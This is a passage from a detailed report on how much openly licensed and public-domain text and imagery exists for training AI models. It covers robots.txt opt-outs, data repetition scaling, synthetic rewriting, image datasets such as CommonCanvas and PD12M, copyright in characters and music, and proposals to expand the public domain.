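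Another reason the models lost so little knowledge is that removing a newspaper's website does not remove all of its articles. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from the *New York Times* site. Filtering reduced these documents' share of the collection only from 0.35% to 0.27%, largely because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. A developer who trains on these copies could still face claims from the newspaper, because a blog that copies an article and does not block crawlers cannot give anyone permission to use it.

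### Losses in medicine

An average over many subjects can hide a loss in one of them. To look for such losses, Fan and colleagues took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, adding back blocked pages from one field at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the tests they chose for each field.

| Test | Filtered pages only | With blocked pages from the field |
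|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Reuters-QA (news) | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| SciQ (school and college science) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only the medical pages improved the scores on both of their tests, and the evidence for this is still thin. PubMedQA has at most 1,000 questions checked by experts, so a gain of 1.6 points represents no more than 16 answers. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, adding the medical pages slightly lowered the PubMedQA score and slightly raised the score on health and science claims, but Fan and colleagues saw a noticeable benefit across the wider set of factual questions from their first experiment. That benefit was less prominent in the longer run, even though the gains on the two medical tests in the table were larger. The study therefore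 does not show whether the loss grows or shrinks with more training. Fan and colleagues also accept that their models were too small to show how the loss changes with model size, or to test scientific reasoning rather than recall.

The medical result is also weaker evidence about open data than it first appears. The blocked sites included WebMD and Healthline, whose articles are protected by copyright, but also BioMed Central, which publishes most of its research under open licences. A developer using open data could still get those papers from another source. The blocked science sites also included Stack Exchange, which is openly licensed and appears in the Common Pile. Respecting robots.txt therefore removes some text that is free to use, and it still leaves in a great deal of protected text.

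This makes the study a poor guide to what a developer would lose by using only open data. The Swiss filter kept nearly all the blogs and hobby pages that the Common Pile lacks, and personal blogs made up a slightly larger share of the collection after filtering.

### Apertus: respecting opt-outs at a larger scale

The Swiss universities applied the same filter to Apertus, a family of models released in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They trained both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, over seven times the size of Common Corpus. Applying the January 2025 opt-outs to web pages collected since 2013 removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

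The team also tried to stop Apertus from memorising text by using Goldfish loss, a method that skips a small share of the tokens (about 2% here) when calculating how to adjust the model. The model never learns to predict the skipped tokens in a passage, so its output tends to diverge from the original if it starts to reproduce that passage. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word copying. Like Anchored Decoding, it lowers only the risk of infringing output.

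Apertus shows that a developer can respect opt-outs and still collect enough text for a large model. It doesn't show how much the opt-outs hurt performance, because nobody trained the same model with the opted-out text included. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive. Those weaknesses could just as easily come from a smaller budget or less post-training as from the opt-outs. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site describes a newer version, Apertus 1.5, which adds reasoning and accepts more than text as input. The project still promises to respect opt-outs.

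Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe their data as "permissive content", which is misleading for the web pages. The code used to train Apertus does have permissive licences, but a web page only had to come from a site that had not blocked AI crawlers, and the team treated sites with no available robots.txt file as usable. This fits the EU's exception for text and data mining, although it would miss rights that an owner reserved elsewhere on the site. In the United States, failing to opt out does not grant a licence, so a developer using the same method there would still depend on fair use for most of its text.

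## How much text large models need, and how much is free to use

The Swiss universities could train Apertus on 15 trillion tokens because they kept web pages unless the owner had objected. A developer that uses only open data has far less text. Common Corpus has just under two trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. This comparison overstates the gap in quantity, because the 36 trillion includes machine-written text and a developer can train on the same open text several times. But token counts don't measure the range of subjects, and open text leaves many out because much of it consists of patents, court records and code.

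### How much text developers use

Developers of downloadable models often publish their training token counts. The table takes its figures from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025), *Motif 3* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Prelude 9B*, OpenEuroLLM's announcement of a model that an EU-funded consortium released in December 2026. The table also includes Apertus and Comma for comparison.

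| Model | Developer | Year | Pretraining tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 2026 | 17 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 |
| Apertus | Swiss universities | 2025 | 15 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 2026 | 12.5 |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | 2026 | about 10 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 2026 | 8.2 |
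| Comma 2T | Common Pile team | 2025 | 2 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their current models, so the largest budgets may be well above 36 trillion tokens. Developers that do publish a total rarely explain what is in it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on downloadable models and found that 29 gave a token count, but only two described the data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. The figure of two is uncertain because Türkoğlu used language models to read the reports, and their answers on this point often differed.

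The totals also count repeated and machine-written tokens. Arcee took Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture, for which the data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens by machine. If all of that text went into the mixture, people wrote less than 12 trillion tokens of it, which is still several times what the open datasets contain.

Small differences between the totals mean little, because tokenizers split text differently. Motif's tokenizer can treat several words as a single token, so Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers the company compared.

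### How much text the open datasets contain

The next table separates public-domain text from openly licensed text in the main open datasets. The Common Pile figures are estimates based on four bytes per token. The "other" column covers text that fits neither category or that the developers did not separate.

| Dataset | Public domain (trillions of tokens) | Openly licensed | Other | Material that also appears in other rows |
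|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 1.14 | up to 0.86 | – | Patents, court decisions, research papers, Wikipedia, code, video transcripts |
| KL3M | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.98 (company filings) | Patents, court decisions, federal documents |
| Common Pile, filtered | 0.23 | 0.23 | – | Nearly every type of text in Common Corpus, and federal documents |
| Institutional Books, cleaned | 0.22 | – | – | Probably some old books |
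| MixtureVitae | – | – | 0.21 (open, government and AI-written text) | Government websites |
| Sum, with overlaps counted twice | 1.91 | 1.15 | 1.19 | |

Nobody seems to have measured how much text would remain after removing the overlaps, but it must be between two trillion tokens, the size of Common Corpus alone, and the full sum of about 4.2 trillion. Most of the "other" column is company filings, which the companies may still own.

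A developer building an English model has less text to use. The Common Pile, KL3M without the company filings, and the English parts of Common Corpus and Harvard's books total about 1.9 trillion tokens, including overlaps. One trillion is a reasonable round estimate of what would remain after removing the overlaps and the worst text.

Estimates of how much text is free to use depend heavily on how strictly a developer filters. The Common Pile held about 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering.

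### What repeated text is worth

A developer that runs out of text can train on the same text again. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to nine billion parameters to test how well this works. Training on the same text up to four times worked nearly as well as training on new text. One large model trained four times on 44 billion tokens, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion new tokens.

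To predict the effect of further passes, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed share of the one before, which their results put at about 94%. Adding up the value of all the passes gives approximately

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at 15.4. When R is small, the formula counts repeated tokens as almost equal to fresh ones. As R grows, the total approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*).

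Suppose a developer repeats one trillion tokens until it has filled Qwen3's budget of 36 trillion. That takes 35 repeats:

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−35/15.4)) ≈ 14.8 trillion effective tokens

More repetition could not raise this above 16.4 trillion. On paper, the developer would roughly match Apertus's budget, but would use about 2.4 times as much computing as with fresh text. In the same calculation for larger collections, adding distinct text helps far more than adding passes.

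| Distinct tokens (trillions) | Passes needed to reach 36 trillion | Effective tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 29.0 |
| 9 | 4 | 33.5 |

Other libraries' scanned books might supply about 0.9 trillion tokens. By this formula, they would raise the effective total from 14.8 trillion to about 22 trillion, if the language and age of the books did not matter.

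The estimate for 36 passes is probably too optimistic. In the formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which extra passes made a model worse. They expected better training settings to prevent the damage. Some of their models that made 44 passes got worse partway through training.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found a larger loss from repetition. It compared models with 23 million to 361 million parameters trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to ten passes, depending on the amount of training per parameter. Under Muennighoff's formula, this happens at about the 25th pass. For ten passes through a trillion tokens, the formula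 gives 7.8 trillion effective tokens, whereas Chai and Xiong's most favourable result implies about 5.5 trillion.

Larger models also benefit less from repeated passes through a fixed collection of text. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, one with 127 million parameters kept improving for about 15 passes and one with two billion parameters for only about four. The number of useful passes depended on the number of distinct tokens per parameter. If that relationship held at a thousand times the scale, a model with a trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K2, would stop improving after four or five passes through a trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, and Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters at a time, a design that Chai and Xiong did not test.

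Better training methods could recover some of the loss. Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which keeps a model's numbers small and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that when text was scarce, their largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that ordinary methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with carefully chosen repetition and unlimited computing power. A single small model trained to imitate eight of these models kept 83% of the benefit, so a company would not need to run all of them for its customers.

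If this gain held for larger collections, a trillion open tokens could be as useful as about five trillion. But Kim and colleagues obtained the figure with 200 million tokens, 5,000 times fewer, and it is a limit that no real budget would reach. Competitors could also apply the same methods to the whole web. They have a growing reason to do so, because Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

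Diffusion language models may also help. They fill in gaps throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that they learn more from repeated text.

### Adding code and filtering text

Code is the easiest material to add, because programmers have released so much of it under open licences. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced half of an 84-billion-token training set with Python code and found no decline in performance across 19 language tasks. They suggest adding an equal amount of code to a text collection, then training on the combined data four times. This would turn a trillion tokens of English into eight trillion training tokens, with much less repetition than in the example above.

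But code seems to tolerate less repetition than prose. In one of Chai and Xiong's experiments, models that made 12 passes through web pages still did better than models that made one, while models that made 12 passes through code did clearly worse than models that made one. In a smaller test of seven sources, books tolerated the most repetition, and 16 passes through them did not yet harm the models. This is encouraging for public-domain books, though old ones with scanning errors may behave differently. A developer could repeat its books many times and its code only a few times.

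Filtering makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of a web collection that was most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia. Training on that quarter for almost two passes improved test scores, while removing duplicates did not. Developers with access to the whole web gain more from filtering because they can discard more text and still have enough. A developer using open data would often gain more by recovering text that earlier software missed. Many government reports and university theses are available only as PDFs, and Alibaba used an image-reading model to extract text from a large number of PDFs for Qwen3.

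### Rewriting documents with a language model

A developer can also enlarge a dataset by having a language model rewrite the documents. The model might turn a patent on a bicycle brake into a plain explanation of how the brake works, then into a set of questions and answers. Training on these versions repeats the facts in different words.

Rewriting existing text to make training data is practical at a very large scale. For Trinity Large, DatologyAI produced about 6.5 trillion tokens by rephrasing web text, along with about one trillion in other languages and 800 billion of code. SK Telecom and Alibaba also used machine-written text, so a developer that rewrites open data would be following common practice.

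Rewriting would suit old books especially well. Talkie did poorly on everyday reasoning partly because modern wording was unfamiliar to it, and a rewritten Victorian household manual could keep the advice while teaching modern English. The manual would still lack information about later inventions, such as microwave ovens. A rewriting model could add this from its own training, but the developer would then depend indirectly on protected works, as Talkie's developers did when they used Claude.

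MixtureVitae provides the best evidence for using AI-written text in an open dataset, though it trailed FineWeb-Edu in the comparison described earlier. OpenEuroLLM (2026), which helped develop MixtureVitae, therefore overstates its value for general use by calling it the first permissive dataset to match or outperform strong web datasets such as FineWeb-Edu.

Chai and Xiong tested a way to vary repeated text that takes much less computation. Their software sometimes split a word into different tokens from one pass to the next, so "market" might appear once as a whole and once as "mar" and "ket". This made the models worse at four passes or fewer but reduced the damage from heavy repetition. Going from four to 16 passes raised the loss by 0.218 bits per byte with the usual method and by 0.054 with the varied one. The technique adds no information, but it doesn't need a second model, whose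 training data could raise questions of its own.

### Transcribing speech

Transcribed speech could supply some of the conversational English that open datasets lack, but not much text overall. People speak about 150 words a minute, so an hour of talk produces roughly 12,000 tokens. A trillion tokens would require more than 80 million hours of recordings. The Common Pile's YouTube transcripts contain only about five billion tokens.

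Recordings of congressional hearings and federal agencies' meetings are a safer source than YouTube, although a witness may own the copyright in a prepared statement. They capture people interrupting, explaining and disagreeing, which written reports mostly leave out. But they are heavily weighted towards politics, so they would do little to help a model understand a conversation between friends.

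### Building smaller or more specialised models

A developer could instead build a model that needs less text. An influential 2022 DeepMind study suggested using about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best results from a given amount of computing. By that rule, a trillion tokens is enough for a 50-billion-parameter model, seven times the size of Comma.

In practice, developers use far more text than this. With nine billion parameters, Prelude would need only 180 billion tokens under the rule, but OpenEuroLLM used more than 50 times as many. Additional training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run, and Kim and colleagues note that some developers now use 2,000 tokens per parameter. A small general assistant therefore still needs trillions of tokens to compete with other small assistants.

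Narrowing the model's subject works better. A model that reviews contracts or searches patents has little use for recipes and film reviews, and open data includes much of the best material for these tasks. The developer would still need some general text so that the model could understand questions written in everyday language.

### Why token totals overstate coverage

Company filings make up most of KL3M. Patents, court decisions and other government text make up 43% of the filtered Common Pile, and code makes up another 14%. Old books and newspapers are the largest category in Common Corpus. A developer that combined all three datasets would have plenty of text about mechanical inventions, business risks and legal procedure, but each additional trillion tokens would add little else.

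Much of this text is also repetitive. A company's annual report often repeats the previous year's description of its business and risks, with new figures. Inventors can file several related patents that share one long technical description. Judges explain the rules for summary judgment in thousands of opinions, often by quoting the same earlier case. Software that removes only near-identical documents will leave most of this repetition in place. The repetition formula counts all of it as distinct text, so a model may train on some passages ten times during what the developer believes is the first pass.

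The largest gap in open datasets is writing about everyday life. Besides the blogs and hobby pages that Comma lacked, they contain few product reviews, travel stories or pages about raising children. Their forums are mostly about programming and other technical subjects, so they offer few examples of people consoling a friend or complaining about a landlord.

Modern storytelling is almost as scarce. Most novels, plays, film scripts and song lyrics since 1930 are under copyright. Journalism has a similar gap from the 1930s to the present. Wikipedia covers the main events of that period, but its summaries leave out most of the local detail, interviews and argument found in newspapers.

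The free teaching material is good, but there isn't much of it. The Common Pile's open textbooks and academic books total only about four billion distinct tokens. Openly licensed research papers cover medicine well. Plain-language guides for patients cover it less well, although US health agencies publish some. Nearly every subject has little free text outside English and a few other European languages.

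Repeating text cannot fill these gaps, because a model trained a hundred times on Foodista's recipes would be more likely to memorise them than to learn how people cook in general. But small amounts of the right text can help a great deal, as nine billion words of newspapers did in Norway's Mímir project. A developer with a trillion open tokens may therefore gain more from licensing a few billion words of journalism, fiction and practical advice than from finding another trillion tokens of patents.

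## Image models: LAION-5B's licences and the CommonCanvas experiment

Image generators learn from images paired with descriptions. LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections, lists about 5.85 billion of these pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION built it. Software scanned the web pages in Common Crawl and recorded each image's address and alt text, the short description a page provides for people who cannot see the image. It then discarded about 90% of the pairs because the text did not seem to match the image. LAION did not consider ownership when selecting the pairs. The collection contains only links, so every developer that trains on it must copy the images itself.

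### How few web images carry a clear licence

*AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) examines what would remain of LAION-5B if developers could keep only the images they had clear permission to use. The researchers searched data on two billion images for a clear licence and for clues to who held the rights, then compared the images that had either with the full collection. They had outlined this method in *Licensing, Copyright and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Dalaud and Shcherbakov, 2024).

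Researchers found that fewer than 0.01% of the images they checked were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. At that rate, all of LAION-5B would contain fewer than 585,000 such images.

This is a good estimate of what a developer could salvage from an existing web scrape, but a poor estimate of how many free images exist. Web pages rarely label their pictures with a licence, and when someone copies a freely licensed photograph from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, to a blog, the copy loses its label. Developers have found tens of millions of images with a recorded licence by going directly to museums, Flickr and Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media library.

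Filtering by licence also introduced what Shcherbakov and colleagues call severe bias in the images' technical properties and subjects. This is unsurprising, because those who attach licences to pictures are mostly museums, government agencies and hobby photographers, while shops, film studios and newspapers supply many of the web's pictures of clothes, furniture and famous people. The researchers see a conflict between copyright law, which pushes developers towards the filtered set, and new AI rules that require representative data.

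They found that an opt-out system distorted the collection less, since an image stays in unless its owner objects. But that depends on how many owners object. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face checked an older collection of about three million web images against an opt-out registry and found 25.4% of the addresses listed. The Swiss team that respected robots.txt files lost only 8% of its text. If the objections come mainly from stock-photo agencies and professional artists, an opt-out system could also remove most of the best pictures of some subjects.

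Opting out is also harder for photographers than for websites. Westphal and Preiss (2025) reported for the news service MLex that Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, lost his appeal against LAION in Hamburg in December 2025. The court ruled that his objection was invalid because it was not machine-readable. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes several competing technical standards for machine-readable objections, on which the European Commission has held a consultation. A robots.txt file covers only one site, so it doesn't protect copies of a photograph elsewhere. An objection stored in the image file can remain in those copies, unless a site removes it.

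### The CommonCanvas experiment

*CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested whether Creative Commons photographs could train a model as good as Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI trained on LAION images and released in 2022. The researchers started from a list of 100 million Flickr files, downloaded the photographs again at high resolution and dropped those whose licences forbid adaptations. This left 67.0 million images, but only 26.2 million of them allow commercial use. The other 40.8 million are not openly licensed in the sense used here.

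Even the images licensed for commercial use come with conditions. A later dataset, *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), uses 14.6 million of them that require only credit. Most of the rest probably have share-alike terms.

Fewer than a third of the photographs had any accompanying text, and that text was often just a title or a web address. The team therefore used BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, to write a caption for each one. This took about 1,120 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost roughly $2,200 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

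People then compared pictures from each CommonCanvas model with pictures that Stable Diffusion 2 had produced from the same prompts.

| CommonCanvas model | Parameters in main network (billions) | Training images (millions) | How often people preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, commercial images only | 0.9 | 26.2 | 37% |
| Small, all images | 0.9 | 67.0 | 38% |
| Large, all images | 2.6 | 67.0 | No significant difference from Stable Diffusion 2 |

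The model that matched Stable Diffusion 2 was three times its size and had trained mostly on images licensed only for non-commercial use. But adding those images barely helped the small model, so a large model trained only on images licensed for commercial use might have done nearly as well. The team released such a model, CommonCanvas-XL-C, but did not report ratings for it in the paper.

Another experiment suggests that the number of images was not the main problem. Gokaslan and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of LAION images and found that automatic quality scores worsened only when the sample shrank from 10 million images to one million. But those scores compare the general statistics of real and generated pictures, so they would barely change if a model could not draw one breed of dog.

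CommonCanvas did worse on faces, paintings and general photography. The captions were partly responsible, because Stable Diffusion 2 also scored worse on these tests when the team retrained it on LAION images with BLIP-2 captions. The photographs used to train CommonCanvas were also about a decade old.

The project did not avoid protected material entirely. BLIP-2 had learned from 400 million LAION images, and the component that interprets users' prompts had learned from a different selection of LAION images. This raises the same doubts as Claude's role in training Talkie. Gokaslan and colleagues answer that US copyright law often does not protect short phrases and that a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Given a drawing of Snoopy, for example, BLIP-2 wrote "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". They call this "telephoning", after the children's game in which a whispered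 message changes as it is passed along.

### Checking the images on Source.Plus

Spawning, the start-up behind the opt-out registry, launched a stricter collection in 2024. In *Announcing Source.Plus*, it promised nearly 40 million public-domain and CC0 images "free from copyright infringement". Meyer and colleagues break down the total as 23.1 million from museums, libraries and archives, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wildlife. They estimate that about a quarter of the images showed only pages of text. After removing these, along with small images, duplicates and the half that software rated least attractive, they published 12.4 million as a training set called PD12M.

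Spawning reviewed Wikimedia volunteers' tags and excluded images whose tags implied a restriction. It also waited two weeks before downloading new uploads, giving volunteers time to remove mistakes. Staff checked just over 0.1% of the images by eye. Spawning was more cautious in its legal notice than in its launch announcement, accepting that it cannot guarantee the copyright status of any individual image.

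In Techdirt's *Clearing Rights For A ‘Non-Infringing’ Collection Of AI Training Media Is Hard*, Weinberg traced the first photograph he found on Source.Plus's home page. The site had taken it from Wikimedia Commons, where an account that no longer seems to exist had uploaded it as CC0 in 2023. That account had copied it from Pixabay, a free photo site whose current licence forbids distributing unaltered copies. But Pixabay images uploaded before 9 January 2019 are under CC0, and this one dated from 2016.

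The label was right, but the same label on a photograph uploaded to Pixabay three years later would have been wrong. One photograph isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows how much work a proper check takes, and nobody will do that by hand for 37 million images. As with licence laundering, a developer that relies on an uploader's mistake can still be liable.

### Who owns a photograph of an old work

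Museums are usually more reliable than anonymous uploaders, but some claim copyright in their photographs of old works. In the United States, this claim generally fails for paintings and other flat works. In *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999), a federal court in New York held that an exact photograph of a public-domain painting has no copyright because the photographer adds nothing original. The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to take much the same approach.

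Photographs of sculpture are different, because the photographer chooses the angle, lighting and background, and will usually own copyright in the result. A museum can release its photograph of a Roman statue under CC0, but a developer cannot assume that a picture is free to use just because the statue is old.

Some countries also have heritage laws that control commercial uses of famous works. In 2022, a court in Venice ordered the German company Ravensburger to stop selling a jigsaw puzzle of Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man*, because it had not paid the Italian museum that owns the drawing. A court in Stuttgart ruled in 2024 that the Italian law did not apply outside Italy.

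The text that accompanies a picture may have separate rights. Meyer and colleagues found that some museums release an image freely but put its catalogue description under a stricter licence. They left the descriptions out of PD12M and generated captions instead.

### What newer models can do

Spawning used PD12M to train a model, Public Diffusion. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, its developers said that the partly trained model could already produce painterly images and very detailed photographic ones. But they had found only about ten corgis in the training data, too few for the model to learn to draw one. Their solution was to let artists train it further on their own pictures. Jordan Meyer, one of the developers, cited research suggesting that about 600 images are enough to teach a model a new subject. Spawning planned to release the model the following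 year but does not appear to have done so by December 2026.

Adding openly licensed photographs should solve much of the corgi problem, because many people photograph their dogs. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 100 million training images, mostly from Flickr and the rest from Wikimedia. The dataset includes public-domain, CC0 and CC BY images, and those labelled as having no known restrictions, but excludes images under share-alike and non-commercial licences. It is nearly four times the size of CommonCanvas's commercial set and has fewer licence conditions. It keeps each picture's credit line but omits its web address, which makes checks like Weinberg's harder.

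A team with several of the same members used GPIC to train the Halcyon models, which have up to four billion parameters. Most image generators use a language model trained on web text to interpret prompts. In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that component and let Halcyon learn language only from GPIC's captions. They measured quality as the statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better and two sets of real photographs from GPIC differ by about 7. A version of Halcyon with 1.6 billion parameters scored 35.3, while a rival design that used Alibaba's Qwen3 and was trained on the same pictures scored 41.0.

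Halcyon therefore avoids one of CommonCanvas's links to protected works. It still depends on captions from another Alibaba model, and the team used some ordinary web text to decide how to split words into tokens. The team also trained the models on images only 256 pixels wide, and the component that encodes pictures reproduces small lettering poorly. All the comparisons were with other research models, so they don't show how far Halcyon trails the leading commercial generators.

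Models trained on less open data have produced more impressive results. Aubin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on MONET that can produce images 2,048 pixels wide, and they report competitive scores on two tests of how well pictures match their prompts. MONET's 103.8 million images carry an open licence as a collection, but more than 60% come from LAION and a similar web scrape. The team removed pictures from known stock-photo sites but stated that this was "not a representation of legal clearance". Freepik's *F Lite* describes a safer alternative trained on 80 million images from the company's own licensed stock library.

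### How the shortage differs from text

Among the models developers have tested, a shortage of open data has limited image models less than language models. CommonCanvas was competitive with Stable Diffusion 2 after training on 3% as many images, while a language model trained on a trillion open tokens has to repeat them many times. But Chandrasegaran and colleagues note that the best downloadable image and video models train on hundreds of millions to billions of examples.

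Open images and open text also lack different subjects. Open text has little about hobbies and everyday life, but open photographs show plenty of both, because many amateur photographers choose a Creative Commons licence and few bloggers do. GPIC's sample pictures include ducklings, motocross riders and a row of beer taps. Advertising, fashion, film stills, comics and most modern illustration are much harder to find among open images.

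A developer that accepts only public-domain images loses far more. Old paintings and photographs cannot show a smartphone or a modern city, and Meyer and colleagues warn that digitised collections also over-represent Western culture. Photographs that owners have released under CC0 help, but most of Flickr's open photographs require credit.

Modern styles are scarce even though copyright does not protect a style as such. A model may generally draw in the style of anime, but nearly all anime is under copyright, so the model has few examples to learn from. Spawning considers this an advantage for artists who want to add their own style without influence from other living artists. It also removed recent artists' names from PD12M's captions, in case the captioning model had compared an old painting to a modern artist's work.

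Unlike text, nearly all openly licensed photographs need captions added for training. Machines can now write these cheaply, but their wording affects what a model learns. If the captions call Snoopy a cartoon dog, users cannot easily ask for him by name. The same may be true of a famous bridge or building. Gokaslan and colleagues found that CommonCanvas was worse than Stable Diffusion 2 at drawing celebrities, which they thought might be desirable for privacy. Newer captioning models identify more things by name, and one GPIC caption mentions a "LEGO model of Big Ben". More specific captions make a model more useful, but they probably also teach it the names of more protected characters.

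### Characters and trademarks

Training on openly licensed photographs does not stop a model from drawing copyrighted characters. Gokaslan and colleagues used prompts that hint at a character without naming it, which they took from *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. A request for an ice princess, for instance, could produce something close to Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. CommonCanvas's images resembled the original characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did, but some were still very similar. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that generative models can reproduce copyrighted content without being explicitly trained on it.

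In CommonCanvas's case, the likely explanation is that people photograph toys, murals and costumes and post the pictures under open licences. GPIC's sample images include what seems to be a figurine of a blue-skinned fantasy creature with horns. The photographer can license the photograph, but not the sculptor's design. If a developer were sued over such a character, it could not argue that its model had never had access to the character, an argument it might make about a novel missing from its training text.

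Some characters are free to use only in their earliest form. The Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) entered the US public domain on 1 January 2024, but the sorcerer's robe and hat he wears in *Fantasia* (1940) remain protected until the end of 2035. A federal appeals court applied this principle to Sherlock Holmes in *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014). It held that anyone could use the detective as he appeared in the public-domain stories, while the estate kept control of what the later stories, still under copyright, had added.

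A model is likely to blend these versions. Someone who asks for Mickey Mouse may get the face from 1928 with clothes from 1940, and a developer cannot tell from the caption "Mickey Mouse" on a training photograph which version it shows. No version of Spider-Man is in the US public domain, because he first appeared in 1962 and stays under copyright there until the end of 2057. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in 2025 over pictures of their characters.

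Trademarks can last as long as a company keeps using them. They mainly prevent people from misleading customers about who made or approved a product, so an artist may draw the 1928 Mickey but may not sell the drawing as official Disney merchandise. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court refused to let a studio use trademark law to control a television series whose copyright had expired. Training on a picture that contains a logo is unlikely to mislead customers, but a generated picture might. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court found limited trademark infringement because some outputs carried Getty's watermarks.

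### Songs and recordings

Music has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in each recording, and they can expire decades apart. George and Ira Gershwin's "I Got Rhythm", published in 1930, entered the US public domain on 1 January 2026. A recording released in 1930 stays protected until the end of 2030, because US law protects recordings of that age for 100 years, and Ella Fitzgerald's 1959 version stays protected until February 2067. A developer could train on the original sheet music today, but to train on modern sound, the developer would need openly licensed recordings or new ones made by musicians. If the song is still under copyright, an open licence from a performer is not enough, because the performer can license only the recording.

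## Proposals to digitise and register public-domain works

Many public-domain works are still hard to use. Contracts stop libraries from sharing many of their scans, and copied photographs often lose their licence labels. Several groups have proposed ways for libraries and governments to fix these problems, mostly without changing copyright law.

### Lundblad's case for public investment

Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead public policy work at Google DeepMind, makes the broadest argument in *Expand the public domain to power AI*, an article for the think tank CEPA. He values AI mainly because it helps people learn, and he sees the public domain as part of the infrastructure for learning, comparable to the seas and highways that medieval jurists kept open to everyone. Governments should therefore build and maintain it. He expects an "unprecedented expansion" in which millions of works become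 free over the coming decade, and he makes four requests:

1. Governments should invest in access to public-domain works, through partnerships between public bodies and companies.
2. A European commission on the public domain should find new ways for owners to donate their works. Lawmakers should also test the rules on orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find.
3. Lawmakers should consider radically shorter copyright terms and tie public funding, especially for science, to the growth of the public domain.
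4. Public service content should be free for anyone to use as soon as it is made.

Shorter terms would change copyright law itself, but the other requests mostly would not.

Lundblad does not explain his estimate of "millions". HathiTrust lists fewer than 79,000 volumes that entered the US public domain in 2026, so ten similar years would add fewer than a million. His figure is more plausible if it includes articles, photographs and songs, or works whose copyright expires in other countries. Under current US law, the works that enter the public domain in the US by 2036 will mostly date from the 1930s. Investing in access would therefore add text, but little of it about modern subjects.

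His fourth request would improve coverage more. If it includes public broadcasting, it would add current speech in many European languages, which open datasets badly lack. But broadcasters buy music, film clips and scripts from others, and they would have to pay more to release these for any purpose. New ways to donate works seem less useful, because CC0 already lets owners give up their rights and few commercial publishers have a reason to do so.

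### The books data commons

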